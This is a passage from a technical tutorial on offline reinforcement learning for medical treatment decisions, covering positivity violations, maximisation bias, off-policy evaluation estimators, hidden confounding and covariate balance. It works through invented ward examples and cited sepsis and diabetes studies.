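Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · Var_w[Q_w(s, a)]

Q_w is the value of treatment a in state s in world w, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the two worlds from the start of this section, survival without treatment is 85% or 65%, an average of 75% with a variance of 0.01. Survival with treatment is 62.5% or 72.5%, an average of 67.5% with a variance of 0.0025. Withholding treatment has the higher average, but a λ above 10 reverses the choice because survival without treatment varies more between the worlds. The choice depends on the developer's setting of λ and on which worlds the models include.

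In the intensive-care tests, Delphic learning scored 65.7 when the neurological diagnosis was hidden, compared with 61.8 for the clone and 59.6 for conservative Q-learning. With 14 variables hidden at once, Delphic learning, the clone and conservative Q-learning scored 62.2, 59.6 and 59.3 respectively. With nothing hidden, Delphic learning scored 67.6, slightly below ordinary Q-learning's 68.2. Its policy matched the clinicians' recorded actions more closely than those of the other offline methods, but less closely than the clone's.

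## What if clinicians almost never chose the alternative?

Clinicians in the invented records left 100 of the 1,000 severe patients untreated, and those 100 are the only evidence of how severe patients fare without treatment. If clinicians had treated every severe patient, nobody could tell from the records what withholding treatment would do, even with severity recorded and no hidden confounders. Treating them all would violate positivity, one of the three assumptions that outcome-based learning depends on.

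### Structural and chance violations

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two versions of this assumption. One concerns the whole population of patients:

P(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0 for every type of patient x to whom the policy gives treatment a

The small number ε rules out probabilities so close to zero that estimates become useless. At a probability of 0.001, weighting would count each patient who received the treatment as 1,000 patients. The other version requires the sample to contain at least one patient of type x who received treatment a.

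A structural violation occurs when something about the patients rules the treatment out. For example, doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. Some allergic patients may get penicillin by mistake, so the probability of treatment may not be exactly zero, but few people would want to estimate the value of a policy that gives penicillin to everyone. A policy that gives it only to patients without the allergy avoids the problem.

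A chance violation occurs when clinicians sometimes give the treatment to such patients, but the sample happens to include no examples. Zivich and colleagues present a table in which all 15 patients of one type received the treatment. If clinicians left 1% of such patients untreated, a sample of 15 would still include no untreated patient 86% of the time. The analyst cannot tell from the table alone which kind of violation this is, and needs to know why clinicians treat these patients. More records help with chance violations but not with structural ones, and they cannot fill every gap when X includes a continuous measurement such as exact weight.

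### Better records leave fewer comparable patients

Recording more of the reasons for a decision makes hidden confounding less likely but also makes the decision more predictable. Suppose all 100 untreated severe patients had a high risk of bleeding and none of the 900 treated ones did. If the records omit bleeding risk and it affects survival, the comparison between the two groups is confounded. If the records include it, there are no treated and untreated severe patients with the same bleeding risk to compare.

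D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a limit on how many comparable patients can remain. If the best possible predictor of treatment is right with probability p, then:

share of patients with a propensity between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − p)/η

The limit holds because even the best predictor is wrong at least a fraction η of the time for patients in that range, and those errors cannot exceed its total errors, 1 − p. With η = 0.1, an accuracy of 95% means at most half of all patients are in the range, and 99% means at most a tenth are. A clone's accuracy on new patients also gives a valid limit, because the best predictor is at least as accurate. A more accurate clone therefore means that fewer patients can be in the range, which leaves less data for an outcome learner to use.

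Small differences between the treated and untreated groups also add up over many characteristics. Suppose clinicians treated half of the patients and the records contain 100 unrelated characteristics. Another result from D'Amour and colleagues implies that every propensity can stay between 0.1 and 0.9 only if the two groups' means differ by an average of at most 0.27 standard deviations across the characteristics. With 10,000 characteristics, the limit is 0.027. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies.

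Some reasons for a treatment decision are better left out of the adjustment. A doctor's preference or the pharmacy's stock makes treatment more predictable, but if it is related to survival only through the treatment, leaving it out causes no confounding.

### Long stays leave few matches

When treatment involves a series of decisions, a patient's record directly shows the result of a fixed policy only if every treatment matched the policy's choice. If clinicians make that choice 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, and agreement at each step is independent of agreement at the others, about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸) are treated according to the policy throughout. The table shows how many of 3,855 patients would be.

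| Agreement at each step | 4 steps | 18 steps | 72 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,579 | 69 | 0 |
| 90% | 2,529 | 579 | 2 |
| 95% | 3,140 | 1,531 | 96 |

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a learned treatment policy on data from 3,855 sepsis patients. The policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. On average, only 25 patients received the policy's choices throughout. Even a policy that always picked clinicians' most common choice for the patient's condition matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

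The patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Most of the direct evidence about a policy meant for days of critical illness therefore came from records that ended within about 15 hours. Smit and colleagues point out that adding patients does not necessarily help, because the new patients may not have received the policy's treatments either.

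### What a learner does without data

An outcome model will give a prediction for any treatment, even one that no similar patient received. In the ward described earlier, clinicians treated all 1,000 severe patients, and 600 survived. Among mild patients, 85% survived with treatment and 90% without it, as before. A simple regression that assumes the same treatment effect for everyone estimates from the mild patients that treatment lowers survival by 5 percentage points. It therefore predicts that 65% of severe patients would survive without treatment, compared with 60% with it, so the learner recommends treating nobody. But only 40% of severe patients would actually survive without treatment. If clinicians followed the advice, overall survival would fall from 74.75% to 65%.

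A more flexible model would not solve the problem, because the records fit any prediction for untreated severe patients equally well. The danger is smaller when the model interpolates, meaning it predicts for a patient whose characteristics lie between those of patients who received the treatment. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, describes a geometric test of whether a prediction is interpolation or extrapolation. When there are more than a few characteristics, the predictions for many patients are extrapolations.

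Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar error in real data. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment to death and contained almost no examples of minimal treatment. Liu, Qiao and Altinel (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care*, describe the same risk for severe hyponatraemia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood. Physicians always treat it with concentrated sodium, which doesn't help every patient, so a learned policy might recommend no treatment.

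### Why choosing the maximum favours rare treatments

Rarely used treatments cause a further problem even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose 60% of severe patients survive on the standard drug, and clinicians have used it so often that this rate is known exactly. They have also tried ten other drugs on five severe patients each, and each of these drugs has a true survival rate of 50%. The learner picks the drug with the highest observed survival and keeps the standard one in a tie.

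One of the other drugs looks better than the standard if at least four of its five patients survive. The chance of this is 6/32, or about 19%, for each drug, and 1 − (26/32)¹⁰, or 87%, for at least one of the ten. The learner then switches to a drug with an apparent survival rate of 80% or 100%. Averaged over all possible results, the estimated survival rate of the drug it chooses is 83%, but the true rate is 51%, below the standard drug's 60%.

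This is maximisation bias. The data are as likely to overstate a drug's value as to understate it, but the learner picks the drug that looks best, and that is usually one the data overstate. If clinicians had tried each drug on 500 patients, a drug with a true rate of 50% would almost never show a rate above 60%.

In Q-learning the bias can build up as the algorithm works backwards from the last decision. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount for each four-hour interval. On this scale the clinicians' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. A model fitted to the records valued the learned policy at about 70. That could not be true, because the policy would have to save everyone and also cut the average stay from 13 intervals to fewer than six. Errors in the model may also have contributed to the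 overestimate.

### Rare treatments in real records

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1.3 million visits by 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors had 13 options, including leaving the prescription unchanged or starting one of ten kinds of drug. They left it unchanged at 64.0% of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01%, a ratio of 6,400 to 1. The rarest option therefore had only about 130 examples, and each patient was described by 55 variables. The imbalance was smaller in intensive-care records of sepsis, where the most common of 25 dose combinations made up 27.1% of choices and the rarest 1.9%, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

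A standard Q-learning network trained on the diabetes records matched the doctors' choices at only 1.5% of visits. The study's safety rules excluded SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, for patients with poor kidney function. The network recommended starting one at about 12% of these patients' visits, while doctors did so at 0.2%. A version that penalises treatments rarely seen in the records matched the doctors' choices at 62.5% of visits and broke the kidney rule at only 0.4% of these patients' visits.

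A clone would seldom make such a mistake. If it recommends treatments at the same rates as the doctors, it will suggest the rarest option at about one visit in 10,000. If it always recommends the most common choice for each type of patient, it may never suggest the rarest option.

But an uncommon choice is sometimes the better one. Doctors made no change at 51.2% of visits where the patient's blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect short consultations or limited expertise, and a clone would copy the inaction. Doctors did intensify treatment at 40.3% of these visits, so an outcome learner has many examples for estimating whether intensifying helps. If doctors had never intensified treatment, the clone would not suggest it, and the outcome learner could only extrapolate its effect. Finding out whether it helps would require trying it, preferably in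 a trial.

### Checking for gaps

The simplest check is to plot the estimated propensities of treated and untreated patients side by side. Where only one group appears, the records contain no patients to compare it with. Because the plot doesn't show which kinds of patients are missing from the other group, *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) describes an algorithm called PoRT that searches for them. PoRT fits regression trees, which split patients into subgroups, first using each confounder alone and then using combinations. It reports subgroups in which almost everyone or almost no one received the treatment, except those too small to affect the result.

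Analysts can also check whether the stabilised weights, which multiply each inverse propensity weight by the overall frequency of the treatment, average about 1, as they should. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends checking them separately at every time point, because the group of patients still under observation changes. Only 20 of the 79 intensive-care studies in Smit and colleagues' review reported any check for positivity violations.

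A few patients can determine the result. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examines the decision to order blood tests, including one for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The estimated chance of a BNP test was below 1% in 626 episodes of care, and staff ordered it in three of them. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 9.28% to 10.87%. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the estimate to 8.54%, below the unweighted rate. Capping makes estimates more stable but adds bias, so Smit and colleagues advise analysts to tighten the cap gradually and watch how the estimate changes.

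### Remedies that change the question

Trimming removes patients whose propensity, e(x), is too close to 0 or 1. Overlap weighting keeps them but gives them less influence. It weights each treated patient by 1 − e(x) and each untreated patient by e(x), so patients who were about equally likely to be treated or untreated count most.

Suppose clinicians treated 990 of the 1,000 severe patients and 100 of the 1,000 mild ones, and the effects are still +20 points for severe patients and −5 for mild ones. Trimming patients with propensities below 5% or above 95% removes every severe patient. With overlap weights, severe patients make up about 10% of the weighted population.

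| Method | Patients described | Average effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming or overlap weights | Half severe, half mild | +7.5 points |
| Overlap weights | 10% severe, 90% mild | −2.5 points |
| Trimming | Mild only | −5 points |

All three figures are correct, but for different groups of patients. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that changing the study population can make a study less useful to policymakers, whose own population may differ from the one it describes. A hospital that applied either negative figure to everyone would withhold treatment from the severely ill patients who benefit from it. It is safer to recommend treatments only for kinds of patients whose care varies, and leave other decisions to clinicians. The analysis then shows which option is better where clinicians disagree, which is often where they most want advice.

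Merging treatments into broader categories also increases the number of examples of each. An analyst could replace 25 dose combinations with "vasopressor" and "no vasopressor", but the result would describe the mixture of doses that clinicians used. Removing options can distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learner decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than clinicians, because ventilation was its only option for patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

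Longer time steps leave fewer clinician decisions for a policy to match. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested policies on roughly 2,750 intensive-care stays. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, was 48 for a policy with one-hour steps and 306 for one with eight-hour steps. They used a different minimum sample size to select each policy, so the comparison is rough. But a policy with eight-hour steps cannot respond to a patient who deteriorates after two hours until the next step.

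Shortening the horizon has a similar benefit. If clinicians agree with a policy 80% of the time at each step, 41% of patients are treated according to it for four steps, compared with 1.8% for 18 steps. The four-step analysis estimates the effect of following the policy for 16 hours and then returning to usual care, so it may miss harm that builds up over several days.

Another approach keeps all the patients and estimates the effect of smaller changes in treatment. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that raise or lower the treatment by a set amount, such as giving each patient 10% less fluid than the clinician would have chosen. Researchers can design these policies to satisfy positivity. Zivich and colleagues mention a related method that changes the propensities, for instance by doubling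 every patient's odds of treatment. A patient whom clinicians would never treat has odds of zero and stays untreated, so the method needs no data on what treatment would do to that patient. Both methods estimate the effect of adjusting clinicians' current decisions, so they cannot show what would happen if a model replaced those decisions with its own.

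## Can a new policy be judged from old records?

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data produced under another. A hospital wants such an estimate before it tries a new policy on anyone. The calculations that gave 75% survival in the invented records and 84% in the vasopressor example covered one and two decisions respectively, but a patient with sepsis may need 18 decisions over three days. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on historical data, so the reliability of their claims depends on the estimators they used.

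### Importance sampling

Importance sampling weights each patient's outcome by how much more likely their series of treatments would have been under the new policy, π, than under the clinicians' policy, π_b:

wᵢ = Π_t π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / π_b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. If the new policy always picks a single treatment, any patient who ever received a different one has a weight of zero, and the formula reduces to inverse probability weighting.

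The estimator is unbiased if the clinicians' probabilities are known and the three causal assumptions hold, but it can have high variance. In the earlier example, clinicians made the policy's choice 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, so about 69 of 3,855 patients received treatment that matched the policy at every step. Each would have a weight of 1/0.8¹⁸, or 55.5. If 80 patients happened to match and 72 survived, the estimated survival rate would be 72 × 55.5 / 3,855, or 104%.

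Real data can produce far more extreme estimates. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, every policy's true value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂_WIS = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

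In the example above, this gives 72/80, or 90%. The estimate always falls within the range of the observed outcomes, which greatly reduces the variance. The estimator is biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. With only one patient, the weight cancels, and the estimate is that patient's outcome whatever the new policy is. If the new policy gives every treatment some probability, these one-patient estimates average out to the value of the clinicians' policy, not the new one.

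A weighted average of outcomes with variance σ² has a variance of about σ²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of a simple average of n_eff patients, gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Of the 2,000 patients in the vasopressor example, 350 received both doses. The 150 with low midday pressure each have a weight of 8/3, and the 200 with normal pressure each have a weight of 8. The effective sample size is 2,000² / 13,867, or 288, which is below 350 because the weights are unequal.

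Gottesman and colleagues used the term for a simpler quantity, the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which is the most that n_eff can be. For their learned sepsis policy, this number was the average of 25 out of 3,855 given earlier. Even with equal weights, an estimated survival rate of 80% from 25 patients would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a few dozen patients and concludes that old records are most reliable for refining current practice, because more of the data can be used to evaluate policies close to the clinicians' own.

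Small effective samples also produce misleading rankings. When Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies by weighted importance sampling, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed best. Only patients who received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were mostly at low risk. Weighting should correct for this by giving more influence to very sick patients who went untreated, but it can't if the records contain hardly any such patients.

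Two changes can recover some of the lost data. A stepwise version of the estimator weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes, where a policy can earn a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range, but not when the only reward is survival at the end. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest evaluating policies that assign some probability to several treatments, so that more patients have a non-zero weight. A clinician would then choose among these treatments.

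### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by modelling outcomes. It works like Q-learning, except that it follows the policy under evaluation at later steps instead of taking the maximum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | S′) Q^π(S′, a′) | S = s, A = a]

The analyst solves this by the same repeated updating as in Q-learning, with a regression in each round. The policy's value is then the average prediction at the patients' starting states, s₀:

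V̂_FQE = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ₀) Q̂^π(sᵢ₀, a)

For the policy of giving both vasopressor doses, the evening regression predicts 60% survival at low pressure and 80% at normal pressure. The morning dose leaves 20% of patients with low pressure, so the estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80% = 76%, the same as the weighting estimate. But the 60% comes from all 600 patients who had low pressure and an evening dose, including 450 who had no morning dose, while weighting could use only the 150 of them who had both doses.

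Pooling these patients lowers the variance, but it is valid only if the morning dose affects survival solely through midday pressure (the Markov assumption). If the dose also damaged the kidneys, the estimate would be wrong, and adding more patients would not correct it. Outcome models can therefore be precise but badly biased, like the one that assigned a higher value to the learned sepsis policy than to a policy under which nobody died.

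### Doubly robust evaluation

Doubly robust evaluation starts from the model's predictions and uses importance ratios to correct them. It works backwards through each patient's record from the last decision, after which V̂ is zero:

V̂_t = Σₐ π(a | s_t) Q̂(s_t, a) + [π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)] · [r_t + γV̂_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

The estimate is the average of V̂₀ over patients. As in the single-decision version, it still works if one of the two models is wrong. It has lower variance than importance sampling if the outcome model is good, but the ratios still multiply over time.

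This protection is weaker for long stays. For a policy that always picks one treatment, the ratio is zero whenever the clinician chose another. A patient's survival or death can therefore correct the model only if every treatment matched the policy's choice, which was true of 25 patients on average in the sepsis test. The predictions for everyone else go largely uncorrected. Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted version of the estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy. When they used weighting alone, without the outcome model, the advantage disappeared. They attribute the advantage to overly optimistic predictions from the model.

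### Why evaluation needs a well-calibrated clone

Hospitals do not record π_b, so the analyst has to estimate it with a clone. Every method above except fitted Q-evaluation divides by the clone's probabilities. Evaluating an outcome-based policy therefore usually requires a good clone, even if the policy was trained without one.

A clone needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate. If clinicians give a drug to 60% of similar patients and the clone's estimate is 95%, the clone correctly predicts the most common choice but would give the wrong weight. Small errors also multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.80 at each of 18 steps and the clone's estimate is 0.75, the weight becomes 177 instead of 55.5.

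In a simple navigation task with 15 steps, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change a policy's estimated value by more than 50% (*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, 2018).

They then compared clones on sepsis records, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A neural network's distance from the reference probabilities was 0.21 for the least ill patients and 0.43 for the most ill. A nearest-neighbour model, which uses the treatments given to the most similar patients, was closer, at 0.13 and 0.20. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that inflates every weight equally, but it doesn't cancel one that grows with the severity of illness.

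The reference probabilities came from nearest neighbours among held-out patients, which may have favoured the nearest-neighbour clone. A second test did not have this problem. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups, estimated the value of one group's treatment policy from the other group's records, and compared the estimate with the first group's actual outcomes. With weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error was 2.0 to 2.5 using the nearest-neighbour clone and 4.0 to 4.7 using the neural network. With doubly robust evaluation, the choice of clone made almost no difference because the outcome model largely determined the estimate.

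### Four estimators, one wrong answer

Like the learner, all these estimators assume that the records contain every confounder. When severity is left out of the invented records, the learner recommends treating nobody. Clinicians treated half of these apparently identical patients, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
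| Importance sampling | 850 × 2 / 2,000 | 85% |
| Weighted importance sampling | (850 × 2) / (1,000 × 2) | 85% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Predicted survival without treatment | 85% |
| Doubly robust | 85% plus an average error of 0 | 85% |

The new policy's true survival rate is 65%, so it would lower survival by almost 9 points from the clinicians' 73.75%, although the estimated rate of 85% would suggest an 11-point gain. The 95% confidence interval, about 83% to 87%, accounts only for sampling error. Testing the policy on patients left out of the training data would give the same answer, because the same clinicians chose their treatments for the same unrecorded reasons. Agreement between the four estimators is useful evidence against a badly fitted model, but the unrecorded reasons bias all of them. Sensitivity bounds can show how far off the 85% estimate might be, but they cannot identify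 the true figure.

A hidden confounder also makes a clone look better than it is. Every weight is 1 for a perfect clone, so its estimated survival is the clinicians' 73.75%, but it would achieve only 68.75% without access to severity. No off-policy estimate from these records can detect this 5-point gap.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a related problem with comparing a learned policy to clinicians. The paper models clinicians as choosing treatments at random, at the frequencies recorded for each type of patient. Clinicians who know things about their patients that are missing from the records are likely to achieve better outcomes than the learned policy, even when the estimated value of the clinicians' policy is lower.

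### Agreement with clinicians

Some researchers avoid these estimators and measure how often a model's recommendations match clinicians' decisions. In an earlier variant of the invented ward, clinicians treat 90% of severe patients and, mistakenly, 60% of mild ones. A clone that follows the majority treats everyone, agrees with 75% of decisions and achieves 72.5% survival. The best policy treats only severe patients and achieves 75% survival, but its agreement is lower, at 65%, because it corrects the clinicians' mistake of treating mild patients. Agreement is a fair test of a model meant to imitate clinicians, but it does not measure benefit to patients.

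A more elaborate version compares the outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those of patients whose treatment did not. In the original invented records, 85% of patients survived when their treatment agreed with "treat no one", and 62.5% when it did not. For the best policy, the figures are 75% and 62.5%. The comparison favours "treat no one", even though it has the lowest survival of any policy considered for that ward except treating only mild patients.

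Gottesman and colleagues found the same flaw in plots that had seemed to support learned policies in earlier sepsis studies. These plots show mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. The learned policy produced a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. A policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment produced the same shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

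The main cause is confounding by indication, but the way the researchers grouped doses made the problem worse. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so all but the highest dose group were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommended the highest group, its curve nearly matched the no-treatment curve.

### When random treatment scores well

A simple way to check an evaluation is to apply it to policies that nobody would use. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data and included several such policies. In the comparison below, the reward at each step was the negative of a standard illness severity score, scaled from 0 to 1, and death subtracted a further 1. Values closer to zero are therefore better. The recorded treatment averaged −4.39.

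| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random (two versions) | −3.84 and −3.78 | −0.35 and −0.30 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Alternating | −4.58 | −0.54 |
| Clone | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

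Weighted importance sampling gave one of the two random policies the best score, and scored both above the recorded treatment. Random doses of vasopressors are very unlikely to be better for patients than intensive-care clinicians' decisions, so this result is a reason to doubt the evaluation. The doubly robust estimates are no more believable, because they rank maximum doses for everyone second and value every policy in the table far above the recorded average.

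Three quite different policies share a score of −4.58, possibly because the same few patients carried nearly all the weight in each estimate. If so, the ranking depends more on those patients than on the policies.

Ranking the policies by agreement with clinicians produced yet another order. Implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids evaluating untried treatments, agreed with clinicians most, with an F1 score of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored worst by weighted importance sampling. The deep Q-network agreed least of the learned policies, at 0.06, and scored best by the doubly robust estimate. Either method could therefore look best in a study that reported only one of these measures. Luo and colleagues call for standard evaluation methods and for comparisons with random policies and clones, which many studies omit.

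### Information lost in preparing the data

Analysts compress each patient's history into a simpler state, which can drop a recorded confounder, as in the earlier blood-pressure example. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove exactly when compression is harmless in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. For a single decision, the ratio π(a | h)/π_b(a | h) must be the same for all histories h that share a compressed record. Otherwise the same data can fit more than one value for the new policy, however many patients there are.

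Merging severe and mild patients fails this test. For the policy of treating no one, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 for severe patients and 1/0.9 = 1.1 for mild ones. An analyst who knew both probabilities but not which patients were severe could only conclude that survival under this policy would be between 47% and 92%. That range includes the true rate of 65%, but it extends well above and below the clinicians' 73.75%, so the analyst could not tell whether treating no one would be better or worse than the clinicians' decisions.

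Gottesman and colleagues showed how much such choices matter. They sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy that used only the patient's current cluster, and repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment decisions. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

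Converting irregular records into regular intervals can also obscure the order of events. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had done this, and sepsis studies commonly use four-hour intervals. Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin dose at 10:20. If the analyst combines everything from 8:00 to 12:00, glucose readings taken after the change may appear to be reasons for it. Analysts can avoid this by pairing each dose with measurements from the previous interval, but then the 10:10 reading appears to come after the decision it prompted, as if the extra insulin had raised the patient's glucose. In real intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found that this kind of processing reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin changes.

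Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. A trained program acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular times. The researchers trained a clone and two offline reinforcement-learning models on the program's records, in both original and processed form, then had the models treat the virtual patients. The two reinforcement-learning models clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original records. All three models did worse than the simulated clinician when trained on records processed into four-hour intervals.

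Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failure. On data with two-hour or four-hour intervals, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the models achieved, because the evaluation used the same distorted records as the training. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, which is encouraging, but a program in a simulator can't base its doses on how a patient looks, as a clinician can. The simulator also has fewer measurements than a real ward and sets the timing of decisions at random, which may exaggerate the damage from long intervals.

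In Sun and Tang's sepsis study, moving from one-hour to eight-hour time steps raised the effective sample size, but a larger sample is not necessarily better evidence when longer steps distort the records. Sun and Tang converted treatments between time scales to test each policy on data with other step sizes. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall, although the pattern changed with the learning method. These results also come from off-policy evaluation, so they do not show which step size would be best for patients.

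### Does covariate balance reveal hidden confounding?

Covariate balance is a standard check on weights. If the estimated propensities are right, weighting should give treated and untreated patients the same average characteristics. In the invented records, when the propensities account for severity, the weighted treated group has 900/0.9 = 1,000 severe patients and 100/0.1 = 1,000 mild ones. The weighted untreated group also has 1,000 of each.

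Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the sepsis data that many reinforcement-learning studies use, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. On test data, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps. For fluids alone, with five dose levels, it improved balance for the first four.

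Spear and colleagues show that capping the weights, a common way of stabilising them, can create a false impression of balance. After enough steps every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all the weights are equal and the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Self-normalised weights, another common method, have a similar fault when very few patients share a treatment history. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is inadequate for long series of decisions. They conclude that the studies' results cannot count as statistically robust in either case.

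The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Their check compares patients' characteristics at a later step between groups that received different earlier treatments. In the vasopressor example, even with correct weighting, 20% of patients who received a morning dose have low pressure at midday, compared with 60% of those who did not. The check would count this difference as imbalance, although the drug caused it. Poor balance at later steps therefore does not by itself indicate confounding.

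Spear and colleagues also argue that the check can test for hidden confounding. They show that weights from a propensity model that omits one confounder would leave patients unbalanced. But their calculation compares patients on the omitted confounder as well, which an analyst can do only if somebody recorded it.

For recorded characteristics X, a correct propensity e(X) = P(A = 1 | X) guarantees balance whether or not there is a hidden confounder. For any function g of the recorded characteristics:

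E[A · g(X) / e(X)] = E[g(X) · P(A = 1 | X) / e(X)] = E[g(X)]

The same is true of untreated patients, with 1 − A and 1 − e(X) replacing A and e(X), so the weighted averages of the two groups are equal. Suppose the invented records contain age but not severity, and age is unrelated to severity or treatment. The propensity is then 0.5 for everyone, and average age is the same in both groups, so the check passes. But 90% of treated patients and only 10% of untreated patients are severely ill, so the estimated survival without treatment is 20 percentage points too high.

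For a single decision, the equation implies that a perfectly fitted propensity model always balances the recorded characteristics, so any remaining imbalance comes from chance or a poor fit rather than hidden confounding. Spear and colleagues suggest instead that balance might test only for hidden confounding if the model were flexible enough to fit any pattern, but they did not investigate this.

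The check can find a confounder that somebody recorded but the analyst left out of the model. If a separate database held nurses' severity scores, an analyst could link them to the old records and see the difference between 90% and 10%.

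## Can imitation and outcome learning be combined?

Old records give the best evidence about policies that resemble the clinicians' own, which is a reason to look for policies that use outcomes but stay close to current practice. Weisenthal writes this compromise as one objective:

π* = arg max over π of { E_π[U(A, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂) }

Here π̂ is the clone, d measures the distance between two policies, and λ (lambda) sets how much expected utility the learner will give up to stay close to clinicians' decisions. With λ = 0 the objective is pure outcome-based learning, and with a very large λ the result is the clone. In the original invented records, with severity recorded, outcome-based learning gives 75% survival and the clone gives 73.75%. Values of λ in between give intermediate results.

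A common choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π̂), for which the best policy has a simple form:

π(a | x) ∝ π̂(a | x) · exp(Q(x, a) / λ)

Q(x, a) is the estimated utility of treatment a for patients of type x. The policy starts from the clinicians' probabilities and raises the probabilities of treatments with higher estimated utility. If clinicians never gave a treatment, its probability stays at zero for any λ above zero.

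### Why one λ does not suit every patient

Weisenthal admits that λ is hard to choose, but observes that clinicians choose it implicitly. If a patient wants to avoid side effects above all else, a clinician may advise against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, which amounts to setting λ to zero for that patient.

The right λ also depends on how much evidence the records contain. Suppose clinicians treated 995 of 1,000 severe patients, and four of the five untreated ones happened to survive. Survival without treatment then appears to be 80%, although the true rates are 40% without treatment and 60% with it. Suppose also that clinicians treated 600 of 1,000 mild patients, and the records correctly show 85% survival with treatment and 90% without.

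| λ | Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | True overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
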